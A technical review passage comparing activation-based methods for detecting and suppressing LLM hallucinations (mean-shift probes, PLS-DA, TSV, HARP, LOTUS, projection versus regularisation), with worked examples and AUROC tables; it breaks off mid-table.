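In the following example, topic affects both coordinates equally, and being hallucinated adds 2 to the first coordinate.

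| Question | Truthful answer | Hallucinated answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−3, −3) | (−1, −3) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (3, 3) | (5, 3) | (2, 0) |

SVD of the six centred activations gives a leading direction of about (0.74, 0.68), which accounts for 96% of the variance and mostly follows topic. SVD of the three paired differences gives (1, 0), the direction in which hallucinated answers differ from truthful ones.

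The second calculation works only without the usual centring. All three differences equal (2, 0), so subtracting their average would leave nothing. When every difference runs from truthful to hallucinated, the average contains the truth signal. CCS can centre its differences because it subtracts "No" from "Yes", so the truth component changes sign from question to question.

Ali, Zoabi and Wolf (2025), in *Suppressing VLM Hallucinations with Spectral Representation Filtering*, apply this idea to vision-language models, which describe images and sometimes mention objects that are not there. For each image they have a hallucinated caption that a model wrote and a truthful caption that people verified. They average each caption's activations over its tokens, subtract the truthful average from the hallucinated one to get dᵢ, and compute

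Σ_H = (1/N) Σᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ

Ali and colleagues call this matrix a covariance, but they don't subtract the average difference first, so it keeps the mean shift. Each eigenvalue λⱼ is the average squared difference between paired captions along eigenvector j. They then edit the model's feed-forward weights so that the output along eigenvector j is multiplied by 1/(1 + αλⱼ), which shrinks it a lot where the captions differ greatly and hardly changes it elsewhere.

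This reduces hallucination instead of detecting it. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 19.5% to 15.5% for LLaVA-1.5, from 28.1% to 17.8% for MiniGPT-4 and from 20.6% to 15.4% for mPLUG-Owl2. On a visual question-answering test, accuracy rose from 72.49% to 75.46%. Subtracting the average difference from every activation raised it to only 72.75%. That subtraction moves truthful and hallucinated activations by the same amount, so they stay as far apart as before.

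Replacing the eigenvectors with an SVD of the differences gave 75.28%. The eigenvectors of Σ_H are the singular vectors of the matrix of differences, so both versions use the same directions. Ali and colleagues' claim that SVD misses second-order structure therefore can't explain the 0.18-point gap, which must come from how strongly each version shrinks those directions, or from chance.

Subtraction cancels only what the two members of a pair share. If people edited all the truthful captions and a model wrote all the hallucinated ones, any regular difference between human and machine wording remains in the results, and SVD may rank it first. Ali and colleagues found that a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, and inferred that hallucinations occupy a low-dimensional subspace. Differences between two truthful captions of the same image might well have a few large eigenvalues too,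 so the inference needs a comparison with those differences.

### How much of the signal lies along δ

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured how much worse a detector performs if it uses δ alone. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on three data sets of truthful and hallucinated responses: TruthfulQA (4,135 examples) and two dialogue sets, HaluEval-Dialogue (20,000) and FaithDial (5,848). The models read these responses rather than writing their own, and Lee and colleagues kept the activation at the last token.

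With strictly paired data, δ equals the average of the paired differences, so topic cancels out. Topic still affects each new answer the detector scores, because there is no paired answer to subtract.

The table gives the average AUROC over the nine combinations of model and data set.

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along δ only | 83.4% |
| δ and four further directions | 89.1% |
| Shrinkage discriminant analysis | 92.0% |
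| Logistic regression, no penalty | 92.8% |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 95.2% |
| Logistic regression after removing δ | 49.9% |

The first classifier scores an answer by f·δ, which is the simplest use of labels. The two class means are 1.2 to 1.7 standard deviations apart along δ, even though δ accounts for less than 3% of the variance.

Linear discriminant analysis scores by f·w instead, where

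w = Σ_W⁻¹δ

and Σ_W is the within-class covariance, which records how activations vary among truthful answers alone or hallucinated answers alone. The inverse turns w away from directions in which answers of the same class already vary a lot. With about 4,000 dimensions, Σ_W has some eight million separate entries, and a few thousand examples give a poor estimate of them. Shrinkage pulls the estimate towards a multiple of the identity matrix. Complete shrinkage would make w parallel to δ, and no shrinkage would give ordinary discriminant analysis.

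Logistic regression finds the weights w that best predict the labels, without estimating Σ_W. Lee and colleagues add an L2 penalty, proportional to the squared length of w, to keep it from fitting noise in thousands of directions. The penalty raised AUROC from 92.8% to 95.2%. The 95.2% figure also uses the best layer for each combination, chosen after the fact. Always using the middle layer gave 94.1%.

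The three-question example shows why position along δ is not enough. There, δ is (2, 0), so only the first coordinate affects the ranking. This coordinate is −3, 0 and 3 for the truthful answers and −1, 2 and 5 for the hallucinated ones, so ranking by δ orders only six of the nine truthful-hallucinated pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 67%. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first separates the classes perfectly, giving 0 for every truthful answer and 2 for every hallucinated one. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes and is useless alone, but it measures the topic effect that also shifts the first, so subtracting it removes that effect. Shrinkage discriminant analysis finds almost exactly this combination.

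Marks and Tegmark describe the same effect and disagree with the usual choice of classifier, logistic regression. It tilts its direction to avoid interference from other features, so its weights may not point along truth even when it classifies well. They recommend δ for studying what the model represents, and δ adjusted by the inverse covariance (discriminant analysis) for classifying new examples from the same source. In Lee and colleagues' results, δ alone scores about 12 points below the best linear probe, which suggests that the adjustment matters a lot for detection.

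Shrinkage discriminant analysis recovers 8.6 of those 11.8 points, or 73%. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent complexity comes from the difficulty of estimating a large covariance matrix. This conclusion is reasonable, though it makes the paper's title a little misleading. The classes differ by a mean shift, but reading that shift accurately requires many directions besides δ.

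The drop to 49.9% is probably the least informative result, though it looks the most dramatic. Removing the component along δ makes the averages of the two classes equal. The slope of the logistic loss at w = 0 depends only on the difference between those averages, so it becomes zero, and because the loss is convex, w = 0 minimizes it. The classifier then gives every answer the same score and has an AUROC of about 50%. This would happen with any two classes, so δ is necessary for a linear classifier by construction. In the three-question example, removing δ also gives 50%, although δ alone was a poor detector there.

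A test with a neural network of 256 hidden units gives better support for the linear picture. The network could have used differences other than a shift in the averages, but its AUROC was within 0.2 points of that of penalised logistic regression in all nine cases. Lee and colleagues also found that activations vary in nearly the same way within each class.

### Two sets of scores for the same subspaces

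To compare ways of choosing directions, Lee and colleagues also tested SVD and partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA). SVD finds the direction v that maximises Σᵢ(fᵢ·v)², without using labels. PLS-DA sets yᵢ to 1 for hallucinated answers and 0 for truthful ones and maximises Σᵢyᵢ(fᵢ·v). For centred activations, Σᵢyᵢfᵢ is a multiple of δ, so the first PLS-DA direction is δ. PLS-DA finds later directions by repeating this step on what the earlier ones leave unexplained.

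The paper reports 79.5% for SVD and 92.6% for PLS-DA in one passage, and 92.9% for SVD and 94.1% for PLS-DA in another. The two sets of figures come from different data and, for SVD, different numbers of directions.

| Method | Directions | TruthfulQA | Average of three data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | 5 | 79.5% | – |
| SVD | 100 | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| PLS-DA | 2 | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| PLS-DA | 5 | 92.6% | 94.1% |
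| Penalised logistic regression | all | 94.0% | 95.2% |

With five directions each on TruthfulQA, PLS-DA, which uses labels to choose its directions, scores 13 points higher than SVD, which does not. With 100 directions, SVD scores almost as high as PLS-DA does with five. Most of the signal therefore lies within the 100 directions of largest variance, but the first few miss much of it. A probe trained on labels still has to find the useful combination of SVD directions, so even the 92.9% is a supervised result.

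Small subspaces have an advantage when labels are scarce. PLS-DA with three directions beat logistic regression fitted to the full activations when there were 200 or fewer labelled examples, but did worse with 500 or more. Rescaling the full activations to give every direction equal variance lowered the average AUROC of penalised logistic regression from 95.2% to 79.0%, probably because it amplifies thousands of directions that contain mostly noise.

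### Supplied answers and the model's own answers

The tested model did not write these responses, so δ may reflect a difference in style rather than truth. Lee and colleagues found that response length alone gave an AUROC of 51% to 61%, far below the probes. That rules out length as a shortcut, but true and false responses could still differ in vocabulary, specificity or tone.

They also added multiples of δ to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B while it answered TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. Accuracy varied by 5.8 percentage points across the range of multiples, and the accuracies at both ends of the range fell outside the results for ten random directions. This suggests that δ affects the model's choices, although the paper's definition of δ and its description of the experiment give opposite directions for hallucination.

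A small pilot raises a more serious concern for practical detectors. Lee and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write its own answers to TruthfulQA's 817 questions and counted 370 of the answers as hallucinated. The best probe on supplied answers had an AUROC of 94.3%. Scoring the model's own answers by their position along δ from the supplied answers gave 47.7%, no better than guessing, and this δ was almost at right angles to the corresponding mean difference for the model's own answers. Lee and colleagues therefore limit their claims to supplied pairs. A model's own answers might also have a mean shift, but given these results, one can't assume it is the same shift.

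The same limit applies in reverse to their test of HaloScope, which averaged only 60.6% on the supplied answers. If exactly half the answers are hallucinated, the two class averages are equally far from the centre, so HaloScope's squared score is the same for both, however large the mean shift is.

### The Truthfulness Separator Vector

All the methods so far look for a good direction in unmodified activations. In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, Park, Du and colleagues change the activations first. Truthful and hallucinated answers overlap in their two-dimensional map of final-layer activations, so they learn a vector v, the Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV), to move the two groups apart.

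After the model has written an answer, the detector runs the question and answer through it again and adds the vector at one layer, at every token position:

h ← h + λv

Adding v shifts every activation at that layer by the same amount, so truthful and hallucinated answers become no easier to separate there. But the later layers are nonlinear, so the same shift can affect the two kinds of answer differently by the last layer. Layers 4 to 11 worked best for the two smaller models. Removing v afterwards restores the original model.

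The detector takes the last token's activation at the final layer, rescales it to length 1 and calls it r. It compares r with two prototypes, m_T for truthful answers and m_H for hallucinated ones:

P(truthful) = σ(κ(m_T − m_H)·r)

This is a linear probe on the altered activation, and its direction is the difference between the prototypes. The constant κ sets how sharply the probability changes.

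Training has two stages:

1. With 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA, or 64 for the other data sets, gradient descent adjusts v to make the correct labels as probable as possible. After each step, the prototypes move slightly towards the average r of their class.
2. The detector guesses labels for the unlabelled answers, under the constraint that the share of hallucinated answers matches the share in the labelled set. It adds the 128 most confident guesses to the training data and trains again.

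The constraint serves the same purpose as HaloScope's threshold, but it is calculated rather than found by search. A share estimated from 32 answers can easily be off by nine percentage points, but this seems to do little harm, since deliberately reversing the proportions in the labelled set lowered AUROC by two to three points.

Park and colleagues also use 100 labelled validation answers to choose the layer, so TSV needs 132 or 164 labels in total. The table compares the AUROC of TSV with that of HaloScope and of SAPLMA trained on every label in the collection.

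| Model | Data set | HaloScope | SAPLMA, all labels | TSV, few labels | TSV, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8b | TruthfulQA | 70.6% | 78.2% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8b | TriviaQA | 76.2% | 83.7% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8b | SciQ | 76.1% | 77.3% | 85.8% | 88.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8b | NQ Open | 62.7% | 62.8% | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7b | TruthfulQA | 81.3% | 81.7% | 87.3% | 88.7% |
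| Qwen-2.5-7b | TriviaQA | 73.4% | 82.0% | 79.8% | 84.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7b | SciQ | 76.6% | 81.5% | 82.0% | 84.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7b | NQ Open | 65.7% | 67.9% | 73.8% | 76.2% |

TSV beat HaloScope in every row, by 5 to 14 points, and beat SAPLMA, which trains on fully labelled data, in all but one. The models wrote these answers themselves, so the results bear more directly on practical detection than those on supplied pairs. With GPT-4o as the judge instead of BLEURT, TSV fell to 75.1% on TruthfulQA with LLaMA but still beat HaloScope in all four comparisons.

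The evidence that the activations need changing is weaker. SAPLMA reached 78.2% on TruthfulQA from LLaMA's unaltered activations, so those activations must contain a usable signal. Park and colleagues conclude that reshaping them is critical because the prototypes alone, without v, gave 51% to 54% with the same model.

The low scores may come from the prototypes, which start at random and keep 99% of their old value at each update. With the published settings, 32 examples fit in one batch and the first stage makes 20 updates. The random start then still has about 82% of the weight (0.99²⁰). Such prototypes would rank answers poorly whatever the activations contained. When v is used, training can compensate by moving the activations to fit the prototypes.

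TSV also did worse on larger models in three of four comparisons. On TruthfulQA, it scored 84.2% with the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 but 76.6% with the 70-billion-parameter version. But Lee and colleagues found that AUROC generally rose with model size for ordinary probes on supplied answers.

When Lee and colleagues ran TSV on their supplied answers, it averaged 71.0%, against 95.2% for penalised logistic regression, but the regression had the advantage of labels for four-fifths of each data set. Park and colleagues' comparison favours TSV because they compared it with SAPLMA, a fairly weak probe that logistic regression beat by about three points on Lee and colleagues' data. Neither paper tests a small PLS-DA or penalised linear probe with the same 132 or 164 labels as TSV, so it is unclear how much of TSV's advantage comes from changing the activations and how much from using a few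 labels well.

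## Taking the subspace from model weights or from many layers

The mean difference and PLS-DA use labels to choose directions. The newer methods HARP and LOTUS choose directions without labels and use labels only to train a classifier on the projected activations. HARP takes its directions from one of the model's weight matrices, while LOTUS takes them from the activations of nine layers at once. Each method combines an unusual subspace with ordinary supervised training, so a high score could come from either the subspace or the training.

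### The SVD of the unembedding matrix

Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *HARP*, start with the unembedding matrix W, which turns the final activation h into token scores. SVD factorises it as

W = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are directions in the same space as the activations, so one can write the token scores as

W h = σ₁(v₁·h)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·h)u₂ + … + σ_d(v_d·h)u_d

The singular value σᵢ determines how strongly the part of h along vᵢ affects the scores. If σᵢ is zero, moving h along vᵢ does not change the scores.

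The leading singular vector of W is the direction with the largest effect on the token scores, whereas HaloScope ranks directions by variance. The two rankings can differ because activations can vary a lot along a direction that hardly affects the scores. HARP also finds its directions from the weights alone, without needing any answers.

Hu and colleagues argue that a final activation has to hold both what the model is about to write and the intermediate work that led to it, and that only the first needs to affect the token scores. They therefore call the directions with σᵢ > 0 the semantic subspace and those with σᵢ = 0 the reasoning subspace. They compare this to a person who thinks a problem through and then says only part of it aloud.

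Hu and colleagues acknowledge that singular values of exactly zero are rare in practice, so they use the directions with the smallest singular values, nominally the last 5%. They tried from 32 to 1,024 directions and settled on 256, which is 7.1% of the 3,584 dimensions in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 6.3% of the 4,096 in LLaMA-3.1-8B.

The detector projects each token's final-layer activation onto these directions. A neural network with 1,024 hidden units turns the resulting 256 numbers into a hallucination score between 0 and 1, and the highest token score becomes the answer's score. In one example, the model says the capital of the United States is Shanghai. The token "Shanghai" scores 0.73, while every token in the correct answer scores below 0.01. Taking the maximum suits answers with one wrong word in a fluent sentence, but it also gives long answers more chances of a high score.

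For training, Hu and colleagues generate ten answers to each question. They label an answer correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference exceeds 0.7 or its BLEURT score exceeds 0.5. They train on three-quarters of the data from questions the model got right at least once, and test on the remaining quarter and the questions it never got right. At test time, the detector needs only one answer per question.

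| Model | Data set | HARP | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | NQ Open | 84.0% | 78.9% (EigenScore) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 88.1% | 64.4% (perplexity) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 92.8% | 85.3% (HaloScope) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | TyDiQA-GP | 88.4% | 74.8% (EigenScore) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | NQ Open | 89.4% | 62.7% (HaloScope) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 88.5% | 71.4% (perplexity) |
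| LLaMA-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 92.9% | 76.3% (perplexity) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | TyDiQA-GP | 86.6% | 82.4% (EigenScore) |

EigenScore samples several answers and measures how much their activations differ. *HARP* (ICLR 2026) highlights a 7.5-point lead on TriviaQA with Qwen in its abstract, and the leads in its table range from 4 to 27 points. None of the six competing methods trains on truth labels, though HaloScope uses a few to choose its settings, so the leads reflect the benefit of supervision as well as that of the subspace. In the TSV experiments in the previous section, an ordinary supervised probe on LLaMA-3.1-8B already beat HaloScope by up to 7.6 points.

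The ablation gives better evidence about the subspace because it keeps the labels and classifier the same and changes only the classifier's 256 inputs.

| Input to the classifier | Qwen, NQ Open | Qwen, TruthfulQA | LLaMA, NQ Open | LLaMA, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions with the smallest singular values | 84.0% | 88.1% | 89.4% | 88.5% |
| Random choice of singular vectors | 67.6% | 68.6% | 59.5% | 75.8% |
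| Same number of unprojected features | 62.9% | 70.7% | 70.4% | 73.5% |

Using the directions with the smallest singular values beats a random choice by 13 to 30 points, so it matters which 256 features the classifier gets. However, the version without projection also uses only 256 features and discards more than 90% of the activation. The ablation therefore doesn't test a classifier on the whole activation, which is the obvious alternative for anyone who already has labels.

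### What the trailing directions hold

HARP's argument depends on the trailing directions having almost no effect on the token scores. Hu and colleagues plot the singular values for both models and find that the last 5% are markedly smaller than the others. They also state a formal condition, that √(sum of the trailing σᵢ²) should be much smaller than √(sum of the other σᵢ²). This condition is a weak test because the ratio of the two is fairly small for any model. For the last 5%, the ratio would be √(0.05/0.95), or 23%, if all the singular values were equal, and it is lower whenever they differ because the trailing values are the smallest.

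Results from older models suggest that fewer than 256 directions have singular values near zero. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that the singular values in GPT-2 Small drop sharply to almost zero at around the 755th of 768, so less than 2% of the directions are near zero. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found one very large singular value in LLaMA-2-13B, followed by a long tail that declines only at the very end. If the newer models are similar, many of HARP's directions have small but not negligible singular values.

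A small singular value doesn't guarantee a small effect, because the effect also depends on vᵢ·h. Hu and colleagues report that activations lie more along the trailing directions in deep layers than in shallow ones. But when they removed the trailing components from the final activation and recomputed the token scores, the tokens the model would have chosen stayed at or near the top. This is good evidence that the trailing directions have little influence on which token comes next.

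To argue that the trailing directions hold reasoning, Hu and colleagues rely mainly on the difference between shallow and deep layers, along with a small demonstration. They asked a Qwen model for the capital of Epsilon, an invented place, and got the answer Kaiyuan. When they removed between 8 and 64 trailing directions at layer 22 or 23, the output became an apology or a statement that the model lacked the information. Removing them at the first two layers gave mixed results, including the answer that the capital is Elea.

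They tested only one question and did not compare the result with removing the same number of random directions. The result also doesn't fit the name well, because if these directions held the model's reasoning, we would expect removing them to make the model worse at recognising an unanswerable question.

Cancedda studied the same part of the unembedding matrix in LLaMA-2, the last 5% of the singular vectors. He similarly suspected that models use these directions to carry information over long distances without disturbing the next-token prediction, but he found attention sinks instead. An attention head distributes a fixed total weight over the earlier positions, so when none of them holds useful information, the weight must still go somewhere, usually to the first token. In LLaMA-2-13B, an early feed-forward network marks the first token with a very large vector that lies almost entirely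 in the last 5%.

Cancedda then tested whether the trailing directions do anything else important. Deleting the trailing components from every token sharply raised the model's prediction error. He next replaced each token's trailing components with those from the same position in an unrelated text, which left the first token unchanged because it is the same in every text. The error no longer rose sharply, but it did when he deleted the components from the first token alone. If the model relied on these directions in the other tokens to reason about the text, swapping in another text's components should have raised the error more.

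Attention sinks don't explain HARP's scores, though, because the large vector disappears in the last few layers of LLaMA-2-13B and HARP uses the final layer. Cancedda's result mainly shows that a direction can have little effect on the token scores and still have a function unrelated to reasoning.

Confidence is a more promising explanation. Before multiplying by W, a model rescales the activation to a roughly fixed length, a step that HARP's formula leaves out. Suppose an activation has length 3 and the model adds a component of length 4 along directions where σᵢ is zero. The new length is 5, by the Pythagorean theorem. Rescaling then shrinks the original part, and with it every token score, to 3/5 of its former size. If two tokens had scores 2 points apart, the gap falls to 1.2. The model still prefers the same token, but that token's probability falls from 88% to 77% if those are the only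 two candidates.

Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that work this way in several models, including LLaMA-2-7B, and called them entropy neurons. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over tokens. To check the mechanism, they changed a neuron's activity while holding the rescaling factor fixed. This removed most of the effect in GPT-2, LLaMA-2-7B and Phi-2, but in Pythia and Gemma, rescaling accounted for only 30% to 40% of the effect.

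*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tests this further on a version of GPT-2 Medium that has no rescaling step. In the original model, disabling the three strongest neurons of this kind lowered the entropy by over 3% but changed the prediction error by only 0.1%. In the version without rescaling, disabling them changed neither.

If trailing directions record how unsure a model is, they would help detect hallucinations, since models make more mistakes when unsure. HARP's success would then have nothing to do with reasoning. But the usual measures of confidence can't fully explain its results, since perplexity scored only 50% to 76% on LLaMA in Hu and colleagues' experiments, far below HARP. A supervised classifier trained on the entropy at each token would be a fairer comparison and would help show what the extra numbers in HARP contribute.

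### LOTUS and the Tucker-2 decomposition

HARP uses one layer and scores each token separately. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) presents LOTUS, which combines nine layers and all the tokens of an answer. The nine layers are 15 to 23 in both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-8B.

Answers differ in length, so LOTUS first summarises the tokens. For each layer and each coordinate of the activation, it computes

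- the highest value at any token of the answer
- the 95th and 5th percentiles over the tokens
- the 95th and 5th percentiles of the change from one layer to the next.

Each summary is a matrix X with one row per layer or pair of neighbouring layers and one column per coordinate. With Qwen's 3,584 coordinates, the three matrices together hold 154,112 numbers per answer. LOTUS rescales every entry by its median and spread in the training data, because a few coordinates have very large values that would otherwise dominate.

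One could string each matrix out into a single long vector and apply SVD. Tucker-2 instead looks for a few directions over layers, the columns of U_L, and a few directions over coordinates, the columns of U_F. It reduces X to a small core:

G = U_Lᵀ X U_F

For the matrix of highest values, U_L reduces nine layers to five combinations of layers, and U_F reduces 3,584 coordinates to 64 combinations of coordinates, so G has 5 × 64 = 320 entries. As a smaller example, if X had only two layers and two coordinates, with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), both layers would have the same pattern, with the second twice as strong as the first. With layer direction (0.45, 0.89) and coordinate direction (0.95, 0.32), the core is the single number 7.07. Multiplying it by the outer product of the two directions recovers all four entries, up to rounding.

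LOTUS computes the layer directions U_L and the coordinate directions U_F separately. U_L contains the leading eigenvectors of the sum of XXᵀ over all training answers, which are the leading left singular vectors of the matrices X placed side by side. U_F contains the leading eigenvectors of the sum of XᵀX, which are the leading right singular vectors of the same matrices stacked on top of each other. Tucker-2 therefore amounts to two ordinary SVDs, neither of which uses labels.

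The three cores have 320, 320 and 256 entries, or 896 in total. Sharma and colleagues use labels only at the end, to train a random forest of 200 decision trees on these 896 numbers. They closely follow HARP's labelling procedure and keep all ten answers to each question together in either the training set or the test set.

LOTUS had an AUROC of 79% to 92% with Qwen and 82% to 89% with LLaMA on the same four data sets as HARP. It beat HARP in all eight comparisons, though HARP scored lower in these re-runs than in its published results. The closest competitor was ACT-ViT, a small transformer trained on activations from many layers and tokens. LOTUS scored higher in six of the eight comparisons, once by only 0.1 points, while ACT-ViT scored higher on TriviaQA, by 1.1 points with Qwen and 3.1 with LLaMA. LOTUS also stores less than a third as much data per answer.

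Sharma and colleagues' ablations show that LOTUS loses little performance when most of its design is removed. Using the percentiles alone, with 320 numbers, lowered the average score by only 0.13 points compared with using all three summaries. Using one combination of layers instead of five cut the total to 192 numbers and changed the AUROC by between −1.2 and +0.3 points on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP. With eight combinations of coordinates instead of 64, LOTUS used 112 numbers and lost 1.1 to 1.6 points. An extended version that kept the rough order of the tokens gained at most 0.4 points.

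The choice of layers made a larger difference with LLaMA. On TruthfulQA, layers 3 to 11 scored 91.6%, compared with 89.4% for the nine layers in the main experiments. On TyDiQA-GP, layers 7 to 15 scored 85.6%, compared with 82.5%. Sharma and colleagues fixed the same layers for both models in advance, a cautious choice, but LLaMA did best with different layers. They also tested the best single layer, reduced to 896 numbers by PCA. Its scores ranged from 1.3 points below LOTUS to 0.7 above it, so combining layers contributes little to the success of LOTUS.

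### Projection once labels are available

If Tucker-2 finds structure that matters for hallucination, it should outperform a cruder projection of the same size. Sharma and colleagues compared it with a random projection and with flat PCA, which first flattens each matrix into a vector. All three methods produced 896 features for the same kind of random forest.

| Projection | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Qwen, TyDiQA-GP | LLaMA, TruthfulQA | LLaMA, TyDiQA-GP |
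|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker-2 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.2% | 82.5% |
| Flat PCA | 88.1% | 87.5% | 88.4% | 82.0% |
| Random | 82.9% | 85.4% | 84.3% | 77.2% |

Tucker-2 and flat PCA differ by at most 0.80 points. The random projection loses 2.4 to 5.2 points, so keeping directions of large variance helps. But even directions chosen without any data preserve most of the signal.

The main advantage of Tucker-2 is that it defines its directions with fewer parameters, which makes it less likely to overfit. For Qwen it estimates 1.15 million, against 45.6 million for flat PCA. When Sharma and colleagues cut the training questions to a tenth, flat PCA scored 2.7 points below Tucker-2 on average and 5.1 points below in the worst case. The average gap was about 1.2 points with half or a quarter of the questions, and about 0.9 with a twentieth. However, they also fitted the projections on the reduced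 data, although this step needs no labels. Someone with few labels but many unlabelled answers could fit flat PCA on all the answers, which might narrow the gap.

These experiments compare projections only with each other, so they can't show what projection adds over using the whole activation. *Grounding Probes* makes that comparison. An observer model reads retrieved passages, a question and another model's answer. A linear probe on the observer's activations then predicts whether the passages support the answer. The training set has 15,090 human-labeled answers. The table gives the AUROC on 2,700 test answers, with the default penalty on large weights in both columns.

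| Observer | Dimensions | Whole activation | 512 principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 85.1% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 81.0% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 78.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5,120 | 80.1% | 89.4% |

Projection raises every observer's score by 3 to 10 points by reducing overfitting. The clearest case is the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, where the probe on the whole activation memorised the training answers, scoring 99.95% on the training data but only 80.1% on the test data. Projection reduced the gap between training and test scores from 9–20 points to about one. The smallest observer gained the least, as expected if the overfitting comes from fitting too many weights to too few examples.

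A stronger penalty can also prevent memorisation. *Grounding Probes* tried eleven strengths for the L2 penalty and chose among them using only the training data. The probe on the whole activation then scored 88.6% to 90.0%, which was 0.6 to 1.0 points above the projected probe for every observer. With 512 components, the penalty's strength hardly mattered. *Grounding Probes* concludes that projection and regularisation are substitutes, and keeps the projection only because it works without a search for the right penalty.

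The algebra explains why they are substitutes. A linear probe on projected activations computes w·(V_kᵀh) + b, where V_k has the k chosen directions as its columns. This equals (V_k w)·h + b, which is a linear probe on the whole activation with weights V_k w. Projection therefore gives a linear probe no new boundaries. It only removes some from the search, which improves test scores when the removed ones would have fitted the training answers by accident.

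An L2 penalty removes nothing but makes some boundaries more costly. For linear regression, where the formula is exact, a penalty of strength λ multiplies the fitted contribution of principal component j by

σⱼ² / (σⱼ² + λ)

If three components have σ² of 100, 10 and 1, and λ is 10, the factors are 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09. Projection onto the first component would use factors of 1, 0 and 0. Both methods give more weight to directions of large variance, but the penalty reduces the weights gradually, so a strong signal in a later component can still contribute. This may be why the tuned penalty performed slightly better. Lee and colleagues' finding that a small PLS-DA subspace helps only when labels are scarce is consistent with this explanation.

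LOTUS shows the same pattern when logistic regression replaces the random forest. Dropping numbers helped only on the smaller dataset, where labels were scarce. With LLaMA on TruthfulQA, the classifier scored 79.4% using all 896 numbers and 83.1% using only the 256 from changes between layers. On TriviaQA, which has about twelve times as many questions, the full set did best, with 85.2% against 82.2%.

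Overfitting may not fully explain why projection helps other classifiers. A decision tree usually splits on one number at a time, so changing the axes can help it even if no information is removed. For Qwen, projection cuts the first layer of HARP's network from about 3.7 million weights to 262,000, which should limit memorisation considerably. But in HARP's ablation, a network with the same number of weights scored much worse when it used random directions, so the choice of directions seems to matter there too. Separating the two effects would require training the same network on the whole activation with a tuned penalty, and on the activation's 256 leading principal components.

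## The view that activations record recall, not truth

HARP may detect errors because its trailing directions record how unsure the model is. Every other direction that separates truthful from hallucinated answers may also record something other than truth. The main alternative is recall, or whether the model drew its answer from associations it stored in training instead of making a plausible guess. Recalled answers are usually right and guesses are usually wrong, so a direction that recorded only recall would look like a truth direction in most tests.

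The case for this view starts with the associations models learn from words that often appear together in text, such as "Barack Obama" and "Chicago". A model can use this association to complete a true sentence about Obama's career, but also to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". If the same association produces both answers by the same steps, their activations may well look alike.

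Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) introduce their experiments with this example in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. They present the claim that Obama studied in Chicago as a correct completion, but he taught law there and studied elsewhere, so their example accidentally illustrates the problem well.

### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

Cheang and colleagues call a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depends strongly on what the model has stored about the subject of the question. An example is the answer that Obama was born in Chicago. An unassociated hallucination depends only weakly on the subject. If a model has stored nothing about Brenda Johnston and answers that she was born in Portland, it might have given the same answer for many other people.

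To compare the two, they built 12,293 queries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and gave them to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Each query asks for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, for example "The name of the father of Joe Biden is". They left out places because a city, a state or a country could each be a correct answer, so the Obama example isn't in the data.

They then ran each query again while blocking attention from the subject's tokens, so that later positions received no information about the person. If P and Q are the model's next-token probabilities before and after blocking, the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the change:

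JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if P and Q share no possible tokens. A wrong answer counts as associated if its divergence exceeds the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

| Model | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
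| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations are 16% of LLaMA's errors, but they are much more common in answers about well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. In the most popular group, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated hallucinations made up 29% of the errors. People probably ask about famous subjects more often, so the 16% may understate the share of associated hallucinations among errors in practice.

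### Detection and refusal

Cheang and colleagues trained separate detectors for the two kinds of error, each on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 hallucinated ones. They tested on 200 of each and averaged the results over five random splits. Three detectors were probes that each used one part of the model's internals: the activation at the subject's last token, the attention from the last token to the subject, or the last token's activation at the final layer. Of the other two, one used only the probability of the answer and the other only the number of page views. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B.

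| Detector | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Subject activation | 91% | 65% |
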